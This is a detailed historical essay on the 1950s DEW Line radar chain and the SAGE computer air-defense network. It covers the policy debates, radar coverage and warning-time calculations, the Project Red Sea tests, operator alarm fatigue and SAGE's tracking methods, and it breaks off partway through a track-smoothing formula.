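# SAGE and the DEW Line: a crash air defense overtaken by a changing threat

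## Why the United States and Canada decided to build against the bomber

The Distant Early Warning Line, or DEW Line, was a chain of radar stations that the United States and Canada built along the Arctic edge of Alaska and Canada in the 1950s. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a computer network that combined reports from many radars and directed fighters and missiles toward attacking aircraft. Both were meant to defend against Soviet long-range bombers carrying atomic bombs. Both were crash programs, whose builders accepted higher cost and risk to finish sooner. Neither could stop an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that carries a warhead between continents in about half an hour. The first ICBM tests came as the DEW Line opened, and within a few years of SAGE's completion the missile had replaced the bomber as the main threat. People now planning defenses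 against AI systems face a similar problem, since methods of attack may change faster than anyone can build against them.

A radar sends out radio waves and locates an aircraft by the echo. The waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides distant, low-flying aircraft. An interceptor is a fighter built to shoot down bombers. A controller on the ground usually directs its pilot by radio. The Strategic Air Command, or SAC, was the American long-range bomber force. Its purpose was deterrence, which means keeping an enemy from attacking by making him expect ruinous retaliation. Air defense limits the damage if deterrence fails. In the 1950s SAC and air defense drew on the same budget, and much of the dispute described below was over that money.

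### The threat as it looked in 1949 and 1950

For four years after the Second World War, the United States spent little on air defense. According to *Searching the Skies* (Winkler, 1997), the Air Defense Command, the part of the Air Force responsible for it, ran two radar stations at the end of 1947. Air Force planners wanted 374 in the continental United States alone. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, thought that too expensive and approved a plan for 85, ten of them in Alaska. His successor kept the money for that plan out of the budget.

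*The Emerging Shield*, the Air Force's own history of its air defenses, reports that most intelligence agencies expected no Soviet atomic bomb before 1952 at the earliest (Schaffel, 1991). That forecast was an argument for waiting, but the Soviet Union exploded a bomb on August 29, 1949. Five days later an American weather plane collected radioactive dust from the air east of Kamchatka, and on September 23 President Truman told the public about the explosion.

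To deliver its atomic bombs, the Soviet Union had the Tu-4, a propeller-driven bomber patterned on the American B-29. It could reach every important American city but could not fly home, and American planners assumed that Soviet commanders would sacrifice the aircraft and crews. The shortest route from Soviet bases crossed the Arctic and then Canada, so the United States and Canada had to build the defense jointly. Schaffel recounts that intelligence officers had identified only 30 Tu-4s in operational units in early 1950 but expected 1,200 by mid-1952, along with 45 to 90 atomic bombs. Air Force planners expected the danger to become serious in July 1952, which was also the earliest they thought they could have a minimal defense working.

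General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked the other service chiefs in November 1949 to treat air defense with the urgency of the wartime project that built the first atomic bomb. They put off a decision. Meanwhile, the Air Force ran a stopgap network called Lashup. Winkler finds the name apt because crews literally lashed wartime antennas to wooden platforms. The network had 44 stations by mid-1950.

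Between June 18 and 24, 1950, SAC bombers tested the air defenses of the Pacific Northwest by flying sixty mock strikes against Seattle and the atomic plant at Hanford. The evaluators judged that in a high-altitude attack the people of Seattle would have had time to take cover, though the defenders would probably not have saved the city. In a low-altitude attack, people would probably not have had time to take cover. Colonel George Brown, a staff officer, called the whole organization "a training establishment which, incidentally, has some actual operational capability."

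North Korea invaded South Korea the next day. The American chiefs of staff thought the invasion might be the start of a general war and put the air defenses on special alert. In September, Congress, which had been slow to provide money, voted an extra $40 million for radar stations. The two air forces had agreed that June on a proposal for 31 more stations in Canada. Canadian officials balked at the cost, according to an Air Defense Command history of the DEW Line, but signed in 1951 after the United States offered to pay two-thirds. The stations along the border became known as the Pinetree Line.

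None of this reassured General Benjamin Chidlaw, who took over the Air Defense Command in 1951. Vandenberg had led the public to believe that an enlarged force would stop two or three bombers in ten. Chidlaw had his staff recalculate the figure, then checked it with analysts at RAND (the Air Force's research organization), the Pentagon's weapons evaluators and the scientists at Cambridge. Schaffel reports that they agreed even one in ten could be too hopeful.

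### What the scientists proposed

One of those scientists was George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). After the Soviet test, he arranged a visit to a radar station, where he found wartime equipment, operators with almost no training in air defense, and radios that a nuclear explosion would disrupt. He wrote to the Air Force's scientific advisers in November 1949. Within six weeks, the Air Force gave him a committee of eight, which met weekly from January 1950.

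The Valley Committee began by considering how a Soviet bomber would attack, according to the official history of Lincoln Laboratory, which grew out of this work. The crew would cross the polar region at high altitude, where it could detect an American radar before the radar detected the aircraft. The pilot would then descend below the beam. He would lose little range, because he would have to fly low for only about a tenth of the journey. The existing radars were so far apart that he could find a clear path to almost any city.

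The remedy was to put many radars close together, but no headquarters could merge hundreds of reports in time to steer a fighter, because crews at each station plotted aircraft by hand with grease pencils and passed reports by telephone and teletype. Valley proposed sending the radar signals over telephone lines to a central computer, to be processed as they arrived. The computer makers he telephoned thought he was a crackpot. MIT was already building a suitable machine, Whirlwind, which its Navy sponsor was about to drop. In September 1950 the committee flew an aircraft past a radar at Hanscom Field, outside Boston, and watched its track appear on Whirlwind's screen.

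The Air Force now wanted MIT to set up a laboratory for the purpose. James Killian, the university's president, was reluctant to take on another large military project and first asked for a study of whether it was needed. Project Charles, a group of 28 scientists, met from February to August 1951 and endorsed both the laboratory and a central digital computer. The panel had an interest in the outcome, since eleven members had ties to MIT, and most of the group later joined the laboratory. But Chidlaw's figures supported its recommendations, as did a RAND study of October 1951, which concluded that the existing defenses could not cope with the Tu-4s expected by the end of 1953. MIT opened what became Lincoln Laboratory that year, and the laboratory went on to develop SAGE.

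The DEW Line had a separate origin. Air Defense Command's *Seaward Extension of Radar 1946-1956* mentions a joint Canadian and American plan for an early warning line dating from April 1947. The idea came back in the summer of 1952, when about twenty scientists and engineers, and as many part-time consultants, met at MIT under the physicist Jerrold Zacharias. Their sponsors at Lincoln Laboratory wanted to know whether anyone could build a network that gave three to six hours' warning of approaching aircraft. General Laurence Craigie, the Air Force's head of development, also wanted them to look ahead to 1958-64 and consider when ICBMs would become a danger and whether defense against them was possible. Their final report concentrated on warning of aircraft.

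The Summer Study Group proposed a belt of radar coverage from Alaska to Greenland, with extensions across the oceans to Hawaii and Scotland. A new kind of radar made this look affordable because it sounded an alarm when it picked up a target, so ten people could run a station without anyone watching a screen all day. The scientists estimated that the system would cost about $370 million to install and $106 million a year to operate, and they wanted the northernmost part finished by the end of 1954.

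### The case against the line, and the reply

The Air Force had paid for much of this research but disliked where it had led, and it objected first to the cost. A Pentagon working group under General James Briggs reported in October 1952 that the money to build the line would come out of the budget for offensive forces. The Air Force believed that only fear of SAC held the Soviet Union back, so it thought this transfer would reduce safety, however good the radars were. Even though he would have commanded the new defenses, Chidlaw worried that somebody in high office would "push the panic button." He thought that beyond a certain point, more spending on air defense would not be worthwhile.

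The second objection, from Air Force officers, was that a radar fence in the Arctic would lull Americans into a false sense of security, as the Maginot Line had lulled the French, while taking money needed by the force that could win a war. France had built the Maginot Line, a belt of frontier forts, in the 1930s, and the German army went around it in 1940.

They also doubted the equipment. Nobody had run such radars through an Arctic winter or shown that a station on the polar coast could reliably get a message to the United States. According to the Air Defense Command, RAND's analysts advised in a November 1952 paper against any commitment until someone had demonstrated Arctic communications. They wanted other projects funded first, including radars at home to detect low-flying aircraft and airborne and shipborne radars off the coasts. To protect SAC, they preferred to change where its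 bombers were based, build shelters for them and keep more of them on alert.

The scientists answered the argument about priorities by saying that every other part of a defense depends on warning. Interceptors, missiles and civil defense all need time to get ready, and none of them can start until somebody knows for certain that an attack has begun. Spending on warning therefore makes the rest of the system more useful. The argument is sound, but it does not settle how much a given amount of warning is worth, and the group admitted that the value of extra time was hard to calculate.

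Critics likened air defense to the Maginot Line, and its supporters turned the charge around. They argued that France's mistake was to put everything into one rigid idea, and that a country relying on its bombers alone was making the same mistake. They called this "a dangerous Maginot Line psychology," which infuriated the Air Force. The comparison didn't help either side judge whether a particular line of radars was worth building.

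The discovery that SAC needed the warning too, because bombers on the ground are easy targets, narrowed the gap. RAND had been studying since the summer of 1951 how the strike force would fare under atomic attack, and Vandenberg had the work sped up in 1952. He came to argue that air defense not only reduced the damage to cities but also preserved the force that deterred an attack. According to Schaffel, this led the Air Force to put early warning ahead of interceptors and guns. But the Air Force did not immediately support building in the Arctic. Most of its leaders expected a crisis to precede any attack, so SAC would already be on alert, and they wanted the inner defenses finished first.

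### The quarrel in the newspapers

The dispute had become public by early 1953. Joseph and Stewart Alsop, brothers who wrote a widely read newspaper column, had been attacking the Air Force's neglect of air defense since the previous year. They called for about $4 billion more a year and thought this could buy a nearly leakproof defense within three or four years. Some newspapers said the Air Force and the Defense Department were colluding to block a system that would keep the country safe.

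The other side also had a journalist, Charles Murphy, who was an Air Force reserve officer. In May 1953 he published an unsigned article in *Fortune* alleging that a cabal of scientists, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted to do away with SAC. In July, Oppenheimer wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that an officer of the Air Defense Command had told him that protecting the American public against atomic attack was not really policy.

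Schaffel finds no evidence that the scientists proposed abolishing SAC, and he thinks the Alsops unfairly portrayed the Air Force as caring only about bombers. Truman had decided in favor of the line before 1953 began, so it is hard to tell how much the campaign changed.

### The decision, 1952 to 1954

Truman's civilian advisers persuaded him to build a warning network. The head of the National Security Resources Board, which dealt with civil defense, took up the proposal in September 1952, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson supported it. Truman at first accepted the Air Force's advice to experiment, and the Defense Department found $20 million for research and trial stations. On December 31, although the chiefs of staff urged caution, he ordered the network to be operational by the end of 1954 and complete a year later.

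Dwight Eisenhower took office wanting a balanced budget and a calmer pace, and his administration studied air defense again. A committee under Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, carried over from the Truman administration, supported a far northern warning line if the experiments succeeded, but doubted that anyone could build a near-perfect defense. The Alsops said the committee's report confirmed the Summer Study, while Murphy called it a rebuttal.

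The new Secretary of Defense wanted an answer from "our own people" and appointed a retired general, Harold Bull. Bull reported on July 22, 1953, that the weakness of the defenses was an "unacceptable risk to our nation's survival." The Air Defense Command treats his report as confirming the Summer Study, but his priorities were closer to the Air Force's. Bull ranked the Mid-Canada Line first, a cheaper chain that Canadian scientists had proposed along roughly the 55th parallel. He ranked the Lincoln computer system second, together with 75 interceptor squadrons and the far northern line, again if tests proved it workable. According to Schaffel, Bull estimated the cost at $34 billion, or about eight years of air defense spending at the 1954 rate.

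The outgoing chiefs of staff questioned these priorities in early August, and the National Security Council, the president's senior committee on defense and foreign policy, postponed its recommendation. Then the Soviet Union exploded a thermonuclear device, less than a year after the first American one. It was smaller than the American device, but an aircraft could carry it, whereas the American one was too unwieldy. The administration played down the news, as Truman had in 1949, and the public again demanded better defenses.

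The National Security Council took up the subject on September 24. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's assistant for national security, briefed the meeting with charts for more than an hour, according to minutes published by the State Department. Eisenhower then approved an amended version of Bull's program, known as NSC 159/4, which the council issued as a guide for current and future budgets. Schaffel regards this paper as the real turning point because it was the first postwar air defense policy that the president, the Secretary of Defense and the chiefs of staff had all approved.

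Other historians put the decision a month later. On October 29 the Council adopted the text that became NSC 162/2, the general strategy known as the New Look. The strategy rested on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation and called for continental defense alongside it. Eisenhower did not believe the United States could ever strike first, so it had to be able to survive a surprise attack. Air defense therefore became part of a strategy of deterrence. In January 1954 the Council ordered SAGE installed as fast as practicable, and in February Eisenhower approved the DEW Line.

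### The bombers they expected, and the money

The planners expected the threat to remain the bomber, and they designed the line for the bombers of 1956 to 1960 rather than for the Tu-4. They predicted jets comparable to the American B-47, with faster models to follow. If a bomber flies twice as fast, the radar that detects it must be twice as far out to give the same warning time. This was the argument for building radar lines beyond the Pinetree Line, first across the middle of Canada and then along the Arctic coast. The joint planning committee wanted at least two hours' warning of an attack by supersonic bombers from any direction across the pole.

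Cost had been the strongest objection in 1952, but for a short time it lost its force. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes a general feeling after the Council's decision that the country had to do the job and that "money was no object." Officials quickly approved the DEW Line, SAGE, radar platforms in the Atlantic, new interceptors and a long-range antiaircraft missile called BOMARC. Even so, Eisenhower had accepted Bull's program only so far as it fitted a balanced budget, and nobody had permission to fund it by cutting SAC. Cost mattered less partly because the bills were not yet large. Most of the equipment was still in development through 1954 and 1955, and the full price became apparent only in 1956, when the Air Force could begin writing firm contracts for the hardware.

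## How the radar lines detected aircraft and how much warning they gave

### Three lines across Canada

Pinetree, the southernmost of the three lines, was the only one from which controllers could direct fighters. It had 32 large radars, according to the history of the second half of 1958 by NORAD, the joint U.S.-Canadian air defense command formed in 1957. Ten of them stood along the east coast, with six small radars to fill gaps at low altitude, and the other 22 ran from Nova Scotia to Vancouver Island. According to *Distant Early Warning Line Radars* (Naka and Ward, 2000), a standard air defense station had ten to fifteen operators at its screens. Some tracked aircraft, some tried to identify them, and others guided the fighters. Including support staff, such a station needed several hundred people.

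The Pinetree Line gave very little warning. A jet bomber flying at 900 km/h and detected 300 km north of the border would reach it in 20 minutes.

The Mid-Canada Line, near the 55th parallel, became fully operational on January 1, 1958. It worked like a tripwire. A transmitter at one station sent a continuous beam to a receiver at the next, and an aircraft flying between them disturbed the signal. The line detected bombers several hundred kilometers farther north than Pinetree could. It also served as a check on the Arctic radars. The Air Defense Command history *The DEW Line, 1946-1964* points out that an aircraft that slipped past a broken radar there would still have to cross the Mid-Canada Line.

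The line worked like a tripwire, showing that something had crossed but not what it was. Crews identified aircraft by matching each crossing to a flight plan. Bush pilots, who flew small planes from improvised strips far from any telephone, usually could not file one. At first the crews identified fewer than half of the southbound aircraft. According to NORAD, they reported so many "unknowns" that its operations center was disregarding information from the line. Canadian air force researchers then found that the equipment's pen tracings varied with an aircraft's size and speed, so operators could treat anything small and slow as friendly. By December 1958 they were identifying 90.5 percent of all flights.

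The DEW Line ran roughly along the 69th parallel, from Cape Lisburne in Alaska to Cape Dyer on Baffin Island. Six of its 57 stations were main stations, about 500 miles apart, which collected reports and passed them south. Between them stood 23 auxiliary stations with the same radars and 16 to 18 people each. The other 28 were intermediate stations, placed halfway between the larger stations, with four or five people and a single radar transmitter. The crews had to detect aircraft, work out whether they were expected, and report them, but they did not guide fighters.

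### Why a low-flying bomber was hard to detect

Radio waves bend slightly downward as they pass through the lower atmosphere, so a radar reaches a little beyond the visible horizon. Engineers allow for this by treating the earth as if its radius were a third larger than it is. With that correction, the horizon as measured from a height of *h* meters lies about 4.12√*h* kilometers away. The greatest distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft is the sum of their two horizons:

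d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometers, h₁ is the height of the antenna in meters and h₂ is the height of the aircraft.

For an antenna 30 m above level ground, a bomber flying at 10,000 m comes into view at 4.12 × (5.5 + 100), or about 435 km. A bomber flying at 150 m comes into view at 4.12 × (5.5 + 12.2), or about 73 km.

The main search radar on the DEW Line, the FPS-19, could detect aircraft up to about 300 km away and as high as 70,000 feet, according to Wainstein and colleagues. The radar's power, not the horizon, limited how far away it could detect a high-flying bomber, and as many as four stations might detect the same aircraft at once. Coverage did not overlap at low altitude. The search radars stood about 100 miles (160 km) apart, so a bomber midway between two of them was 80 km from each. At an altitude of 150 m, it could fly through a corridor about 14 km wide without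 coming into view of either station.

That calculation allows only for the curve of the earth, and the real gap extended higher. Naka and Ward, who put the spacing at 100 nautical miles (185 km), estimate that an aircraft midway between two stations could pass undetected below about 2,000 feet (600 m). Where smooth ground reflected the radar waves, the gap reached about 4,000 feet.

### The fence beneath the search radars

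The FPS-23 was supposed to close this gap. Its transmitter and receiver stood at neighboring stations about 50 miles apart, and the transmitter sent out a steady wave, whereas an ordinary radar sends out short pulses and times their echoes from one place. An aircraft near the line between the stations reflected part of the wave toward the receiver. As the aircraft moved, the length of the reflected path changed, which slightly shifted the reflected wave's frequency (the Doppler effect). The receiver compared this wave with the one that arrived directly and set off an alarm if their frequencies differed.

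The size of the difference depends on how fast the reflected path is changing. If the transmitter is at one end of a straight baseline of length D and the receiver is at the other, then for an aircraft crossing at right angles with speed v,

f = (v·y/λ) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂)

where f is the difference in frequency, λ is the wavelength, y is the distance still to go to the baseline, and r₁ and r₂ are the aircraft's distances from the two stations. Naka and Ward plot this for a 30-mile baseline, a wavelength of 0.75 m and an aircraft flying at 400 miles an hour at 5,000 feet. If it crosses midway between the stations, the difference is about 150 cycles per second when it is five miles from the baseline and about 32 when it is one mile away. Directly over the baseline, the difference is zero.

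A bird flying at a tenth of that speed produces a tenth of the frequency, so engineers could filter out birds by rejecting low tones. But an aircraft close to the baseline also produces a low tone. The Mid-Canada Line's designers had pointed the two antennas straight at each other, which gives the strongest reflection, but engineers at Lincoln Laboratory thought this would pick up too many birds. For the DEW Line, they turned the antennas slightly to one side, so that an aircraft would cross the beams where its tone was still high, and added a filter. They wanted the equipment to ignore anything flying slower than 125 miles an hour but detect aircraft as low as 200 feet over land and 50 feet over water.

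The horizon limited this equipment as well. On level ground, two antennas 80 km apart would each need to be about 94 m high to have a clear line between them. The builders put the FPS-23's antennas on towers 100 to 400 feet (30 to 122 m) high, depending on the terrain.

### The sea flanks

Soviet bombers could also fly around the ends of the land lines. From July 1957 the Navy kept four radar ships and four radar aircraft stationed between Newfoundland and the Azores, and a year later it set up a similar barrier in the Pacific. Closer to shore, the Air Force flew RC-121s, converted airliners carrying radar. Picket ships and a few Navy blimps patrolled with them, and three radar platforms called Texas Towers stood on the seabed off the northeastern United States. Schaffel also includes a corps of civilian ground observers in the warning network.

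ADC expected radar aircraft two to three hundred miles offshore to add at least 30 minutes of warning. Their height would also let them detect bombers that flew below the coverage of coastal radars. By the horizon formula, a radar at 3,000 m can detect a bomber at 150 m from about 276 km away, nearly four times as far as one on a 30 m mast. The advantage was smaller in practice because the Navy's early search radar could not distinguish a moving aircraft from sea echoes, and the Air Force started with essentially the same equipment.

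The ships and aircraft of the Pacific barrier at first patrolled directly between Midway and Kodiak Island, off Alaska. Officers on the barrier's staff saw that a Soviet pilot could cross the Aleutian Islands, descend, and fly between the ships at low level. The islands' mountains would force him to stay high until he was past them, so in October 1958 the Navy moved the ships close to the islands, where their radars could detect an aircraft before it had time to descend.

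Mechanical problems also limited the patrols. Late in 1958, RC-121s flying from California began having propeller and engine failures. The Air Force limited their takeoff weight, and the regional commander moved their patrols closer to shore. According to NORAD, the aircraft then covered some of the same area as the picket ships and left other areas uncovered.

Six radar stations in the Aleutians began operating in April 1959, and four in Greenland followed in August 1961. Neither group had the FPS-23, because planners thought the terrain made a low-level approach unlikely. The Navy then moved its Atlantic patrols north to connect Greenland with Iceland and Scotland. The whole warning system now stretched nearly 12,000 miles, from Scotland to Midway.

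ADC had argued against extending the line to Scotland. It feared that Soviet bombers would repeatedly feint at the eastern end, wearing down the defenders with false alarms so that a real raid might go unnoticed. Crews on the main line soon had many false alarms that Soviet bombers had not caused.

### How many hours of warning

A bomber's flight time after crossing the DEW Line depended on its speed and the distance it had left to fly. Flying due south from the 69th parallel to the western part of the U.S.-Canadian border, on the 49th, it would cover 20 degrees of latitude, or about 2,220 km. ADC's history puts the line "about 2,000 miles" (3,200 km) north of the border, which is too far for a direct flight south.

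The table uses 300 knots (555 km/h) for a propeller bomber, the speed for which Lincoln Laboratory designed its first automatic alarm. The speeds for the jet and the supersonic bomber are assumed round numbers, with the supersonic bomber flying at about twice the speed of sound.

| Bomber | Speed | Mid-Canada Line to border (670 km) | DEW Line to border (2,220 km) | DEW Line to latitude of Chicago (3,000 km) |
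|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller | 555 km/h | 1 h 12 min | 4 h | 5 h 24 min |
| Jet | 900 km/h | 45 min | 2 h 28 min | 3 h 20 min |
| Supersonic | 2,100 km/h | 19 min | 1 h 3 min | 1 h 26 min |

The Summer Study scientists had wanted three to six hours of warning. The DEW Line gave that much against a propeller bomber, and against a jet whose target lay well inside the United States. It gave more than the planners' minimum of two hours against any jet of this speed. But the planners had set that minimum for supersonic bombers, and a bomber that kept up twice the speed of sound would have reached the border in about an hour. The line gave two hours of warning only if the bomber averaged no more than about 1,110 km/h, roughly the speed of sound at high altitude.

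The supersonic bombers of the period could exceed the speed of sound for only part of a long flight, so their average speed would have been lower than the speed used in the table, and the warning time longer. The FPS-19 could also detect a high-flying aircraft up to 300 km before it reached the line, which adds up to 32 minutes of warning for the propeller bomber, 20 for the jet and 9 for the supersonic bomber. For aircraft flying at low altitude, the radar's range added almost no time.

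### Getting the warning south

Detections had to be relayed south before anyone there could act on them. Time's *NORAD*, a magazine article from Eisenhower's presidency, described a system in which a warning would travel from the Arctic to Colorado Springs within seconds, and red telephones would then carry it to SAC and to the chiefs of staff in Washington. If the president decided to send the bombers, his order could go out within five minutes of the first warning.

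Disturbances in the upper atmosphere made ordinary long-distance radio unreliable in the far north. Stations on the line therefore used higher frequencies, which were disrupted less but normally traveled only in straight lines. To send signals over the horizon, engineers used powerful transmitters and large antennas to scatter them off the atmosphere. Links between neighboring stations used the lower atmosphere. Longer links to the south used a higher layer, which could scatter a signal as far as 1,200 miles.

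The Air Force took over the DEW Line on August 13, 1957. For months afterward, most messages that reached Colorado Springs were garbled. Wainstein and colleagues put the share as high as 98 percent at times. The connection from the main station at Barter Island to Anchorage was so poor that no operational messages passed over it during the last months of 1957.

The faults were partly technical and partly organizational. Operators had no equipment for repeating a message back to check it, and no backup radio. Sixteen companies handled messages on the way south without coordinating, and nobody had published a manual of common procedures. The Air Force eventually made a single AT&T test center in Denver responsible for monitoring all the circuits, and improved the links in Alaska and eastern Canada. By the end of 1958 most of the garbling had stopped.

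The early failures support RAND's warning about Arctic communications, but they did not justify abandoning the line, and most took a little over a year to fix. Until then, a crew could have detected an attack but failed to report it in time.

### Project Red Sea

The Air Force tested the line from May 1 to September 2, 1958, in an exercise called Project Red Sea. Crews flew B-52 bombers and KC-97 tankers across the 13-station section between Cambridge Bay and Hall Beach in northern Canada. They made 73 flights, some in formation, at altitudes from 2,000 to 45,000 feet.

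The search radars detected all 73 targets. Station crews reported 72 of them south, and staff at the operations centers properly received 71. According to NORAD, the evaluators called the line's performance acceptable but concluded that only its detection requirements were being met effectively. They attributed this to overlap between radars rather than operator skill. Some operators had reported none of their targets, which would have gone unreported if a neighboring station had not also detected them.

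Reports took 14 to 17 minutes to reach the operations centers, which is incompatible with the five-minute sequence described in Time. About a third of the reports contained wrong information. A 15-minute delay would use up almost a quarter of the 63 minutes the supersonic bomber in the table would take to fly from the DEW Line to the border.

The flights also tested the search radars at the heights where they worked best. No aircraft flew below 2,000 feet, the height at which Naka and Ward put the top of the gap over rough ground, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well the search radars would have detected a low-flying bomber. Seventy-three flights were too few to show that the line met its specification of detecting an attacking bomber with at least 99.9 percent certainty. If the true detection rate had been 96 percent, all 73 flights would still have been detected about one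 time in 20.

Low-level detection depended on the FPS-23, which performed much worse. It registered only 79 percent of 49 known crossings, missing about ten. Even when it detected an aircraft, the crews did not always pass the report to the controllers at the main station.

### Why the operators stopped listening

The automatic alarms saved manpower, but Naka and Ward trace another reason for them to experiments at Lincoln Laboratory, which showed that people watching for signals soon began to miss them. People in a small dark room watched a meter and pressed a button whenever its needle moved, which happened about once a minute. After 20 minutes of continuous watching, they were missing 40 percent of the signals. Bombers crossing the Arctic would be much rarer than these signals. Psychologists who visited a working radar station on Cape Cod suspected that its operators were falling asleep,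 though none would admit it.

Naka designed an alarm for the search radars that sounded when an echo rose above a set strength. If he set this threshold too high, the alarm would miss aircraft, and if he set it too low, random electrical noise in the receiver would set it off. He aimed for one false alarm a day. The first version checked six bands of distance in each of 100 directions on every turn of the antenna. At two turns a minute, that came to 1,728,000 checks a day, so the chance of a false alarm on each check had to be about six in ten million.

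The radar also had to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an aircraft on each sweep of the antenna, and it had several chances to do so. If the sweeps are independent, the chance of missing an aircraft three times in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

The calculation of false alarms covered only noise inside the receiver, which was the smaller problem in the Arctic. During the Red Sea test, the search radars set off 9,750 alarms, and the evaluators judged only 14 percent of them genuine. They suspected that clouds, ice floes and electronic interference, among other causes, had set off the nearly 8,400 others. If those false alarms came from the seven search radar stations in the test area over the full four months, each station had nine or ten a day.

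The FPS-23 could produce as many as four false alarms a minute. Weather, variations in the power supply and signals from neighboring transmitters set it off, as did birds and bush pilots, despite the filter. After an alarm, the operator had to interpret a barely readable pen tracing. Technicians reduced the interference by changing the angles of the antennas. Bell Laboratories developed a clearer display, but at the end of 1958 the Air Force still did not know when it could install one.

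After so many false alarms, the operators stopped paying attention. NORAD reports that some of them taped down the search radar's alarm control so that the alarm could not ring. This was careless but understandable, because about six of every seven alarms from that radar were false, and checking each one took time from other work. ADC's historians concluded that crews also tended to ignore warnings from the FPS-23, so real targets that it had properly detected might never be reported.

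Sources disagree somewhat about what caused the trouble with the search radar's alarm. Naka and Ward think the crews most likely turned it off because they struggled to tune the receiver. They also recall that trainees in Illinois had connected their radar to the same power supply as the heating and ventilating compressors, so a compressor could set off alarms whenever it started. The evaluators also found the training inadequate, but better training could not have stopped the radar from detecting clouds and ice.

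The Air Force responded by having people watch the screens again. In late 1958 ADC asked Federal Electric, the company that ran the stations, to have someone watch the search radar around the clock, and the company began doing so in January 1959. The search radars could still detect aircraft well, but the crews were back to doing the tedious work that the alarms had been designed to spare them.

The FPS-23 continued to perform poorly. A report of July 1962 described an inspection of two sectors in which the crews detected nine of ten mock intruders. The tenth, which flew low to test the FPS-23, went undetected. Altogether, the FPS-23 failed to register five crossings by the mock intruders and a number by friendly aircraft, although instrument readings showed that it was working within acceptable standards.

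That November, ADC told Air Force headquarters that the FPS-23 "has demonstrated virtually no operational usefulness" and asked to stop operating it as soon as possible. By then missiles had become the greater worry, and NORAD had offered to raise the floor of the DEW Line's required coverage to 5,000 feet.

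## How SAGE turned radar returns into interceptions

The Arctic lines could warn of approaching bombers, but someone still had to guide a fighter or missile to each one. Before SAGE, crews plotted each aircraft by hand on a board, and a controller used the marks to work out the fighter's course. Three of SAGE's engineers, Everett, Zraket and Benington, wrote in their 1957 paper *A Data Processing System for Air Defense* that these methods had hardly changed since the Second World War.

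Simple arithmetic supports the criticism SAGE's builders made of the old system, though they had an interest in making it. If each mark on the board was five minutes old, a propeller bomber flying at 300 knots (nautical miles an hour) would have moved 25 nautical miles (46 km) from its marked position, and a jet flying at 480 knots would have moved 40 (74 km). A controller could allow for the delay while the bomber flew straight, but he would learn of a turn five minutes late.

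Building many short-range radars to detect low-flying bombers added to the work. A radar with a sixth of the range covers a thirty-sixth of the area, so it takes dozens of small sites to replace one large one. Each site measures distance and direction from its own antenna. Suppose one radar detects an aircraft 100 miles away on a bearing of 37 degrees. Another radar, 100 miles east and 50 miles north of the first, detects one 50 miles away on a bearing of 307 degrees. Both have detected the same aircraft, 60 miles east and 80 miles north of the first radar, but their readings are completely different. A crew could match one such pair of readings, but could not do so several times a minute for every aircraft over New England.

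### From the radar to the telephone line

SAGE divided the country into sectors, each run from a direction center with its own computer. In 1957 the planners expected about thirty sectors. The Boston sector stretched from Maine to Connecticut and from New York State to hundreds of miles out to sea. Its direction center was at Stewart Air Force Base in New York.

A bomber approaching Boston would first appear as a run of echoes, because a search radar sends out many pulses while its beam sweeps across an aircraft. The raw radar signal carried far more information than a telephone line could, so the AN/FST-2 reduced it at the radar site. According to FortWiki's *FST-2*, this machine recorded the echoes, or "hits," on a magnetic drum that turned in step with the radar. Once it had enough hits, it composed a short digital message about the target. A military equipment handbook, *MIL-HDBK-162A*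 (1965), adds that the AN/FST-2 calculated the target's range, direction, height and size.

Waiting for several hits filtered out much of the random noise, which seldom appears at the same distance on successive pulses. The designers had to balance false targets against missed ones when they set the number of hits, as with the automatic alarms on the DEW Line.

The messages traveled over ordinary voice-grade telephone circuits at 1,300 pulses a second. If an antenna turned five times a minute, the line could carry 15,600 pulses per turn. That was enough because the line carried only a short description of each target. Several radar sites fed each direction center.

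The small radars that filled gaps at low altitude had no crews and used a simpler converter, the AN/FST-1. Their signals needed more cleaning when received. *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959), a manual by IBM, which made the computers, describes how operators removed echoes from hills and buildings. Each echo appeared on a screen as a blue flash followed by a yellow glow. A light detector above the screen responded only to the blue flashes and passed them on to the computer. The operator painted over unwanted echoes with a liquid that blocked blue light, so the detector no longer registered them, but he could still see their yellow glow.

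Search radars measured distance and direction well but not height. When staff at a direction center needed an aircraft's altitude, the center sent a request to the radar site, where equipment turned a separate height-finding radar toward the target. An operator at the site then picked out the aircraft and sent back its height.

### Predicting, matching and correcting

A single radar report gives a position at one moment. To direct a fighter, the center needed a track, which is a running estimate of an aircraft's position, speed and direction. Robert Wieser of Lincoln Laboratory explained how the computer built tracks in *Cape Cod System and Demonstration* (1953), a talk at a demonstration of SAGE's experimental forerunner, the Cape Cod System. The computer converted each report from a distance and direction to a position on a common map. It then compared the report with its existing tracks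 to find which aircraft the report belonged to, updated that aircraft's position and velocity, and predicted where it would be at the next report. If no report came, the computer moved the track forward along its last course.

The computer can match new reports to aircraft because it predicts where each aircraft should be. Even when two aircraft are only a few miles apart, it can assign a report to the nearer predicted position. Engineers usually set a boundary, called a gate, around the predicted position so that the computer ignores reports outside it. A narrow gate may lose an aircraft that turns sharply, but widening it may let in another aircraft's report.

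Radar measurements contain errors, so the computer should not simply move the track to each new report. Wieser said that it calculated a "smoothed" position and velocity. The formulas below are a simple textbook method of doing this, given as an illustration and not as SAGE's own rule. Let x be the aircraft's last estimated position along a line, v its estimated speed, and T the time between reports:

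predicted position = x + vT

error = reported position − predicted position

new position = predicted position + a × error

new speed = v + b × error / T

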